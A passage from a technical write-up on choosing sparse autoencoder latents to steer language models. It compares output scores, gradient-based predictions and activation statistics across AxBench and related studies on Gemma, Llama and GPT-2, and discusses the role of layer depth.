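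| Method | Layer 20 rating | Filtered latents as a share of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 51% |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 70% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 87% |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 91% |

They seem to have meant the best method that changes the model's internal representations. In describing layer 31, they include ReFT-r1 in that group but not LoReFT, so the figure should be 87%.

Even 87% may be too high. AxBench pairs each concept with a latent, so removing a latent also removes its concept from the average, while the other methods' averages still cover all the concepts. If the remaining concepts are easier to steer towards, every method would do better on them. Arad and colleagues could check this by recalculating the other methods' ratings on only the remaining concepts.

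The two layers also show that depth alone is a poor guide. Layer 20 is just before the midpoint of this 42-layer model, in the half where a typical latent has an output score near zero. Its latents do worse than those in layer 31 without a filter, but better with the strictest filter. Using only the last third of the model would have excluded the best group of latents in the experiment.

### Choosing latents by their activations

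Most people still choose latents for steering based on when they activate, since activation data is easy to collect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activation data doesn't in general determine what an intervention will do.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates that are always equal on natural text. A model could calculate a token's score in any of these ways:

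| Score | On natural text (x, x) | Change if steering adds 1 to the first coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × first | 2x | +2 |
| first + second | 2x | +1 |
| 3 × second − first | 2x | −1 |

All three give the same score on every natural text, so no statistic from those texts can distinguish them. Steering moves the residual stream outside the range found in natural text, where the three differ in both the size and the sign of the effect.

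Someone with access to the model's weights can calculate the effect of a small change from the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate:

predicted effect = average of (change to the stream · gradient of the output)

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared its predictions with those of linear probes fitted to activations, using dictionaries for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They removed single latents, and in the cases where this had an effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly 91% to 97% of the time, and the probes 17% to 35%. The probes probably did worse than chance because they use only the last position, so they predict no change when a latent is active only at earlier positions.

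In one example chosen as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed that probability, while removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

Activation data can still be useful in practice despite the proof. Jørgensen and Hansen used it to match latents in layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B to Stack Exchange tags such as "baseball". They measured the share of tokens in each post on which a latent was active, and looked for latents whose activity best separated posts with a tag from posts without it. They then dropped latents with output scores below 0.001 and kept the 50 best matches.

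Latents chosen this way performed almost as well as LoRA on AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also report that using only the pipeline's interpretability-based parts, which rely on activations, they found latents with a surprisingly strong causal link to their labels. So the output score may not be necessary if the activation evidence is good enough.

This result seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' view that activations are a poor guide to which latents steer well. But the two methods use activations very differently. A latent that is active throughout posts about baseball probably represents the topic, while one that peaks on "primary" may represent only the current word. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench used one strength for all, and Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so their results favour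 concepts that have a good latent.

Activation statistics can also miss useful latents when many are used together for steering. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B with sets of latents that were more active on desired outputs than on undesired ones. They replaced the lower half of a top-100 list with random latents from ranks 51 to 150, and some of the new sets worked better than the original.

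Their explanation is that a dictionary often splits one concept among several latents with similar write directions but different activation statistics. Their method therefore adds latents whose write directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones. This makes sense, because steering adds a latent's write direction regardless of what usually activates the latent. The method raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points and the largest was 4.5.

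### Depth as a rule for choosing latents

Depth helps in deciding where to look first, but each latent still needs its own measurement before anyone relies on it for steering. At six seconds per latent, computing output scores for all 16,000 latents in one layer would take about 27 hours on one GPU, while scoring 50 candidates takes five minutes. A sensible procedure is to use activations to find candidates across a wide range of layers, then score them and steer with the best few.

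The measurement should also fit the purpose. The output score is convenient when the aim is to make the model use a latent's listed words. But it doesn't account for suppressed tokens, so it could rule out the latents needed to make a particular answer less likely. A gradient towards that answer would be a better first test, followed by steering at full strength, because the gradient reliably predicts only the effects of small changes.
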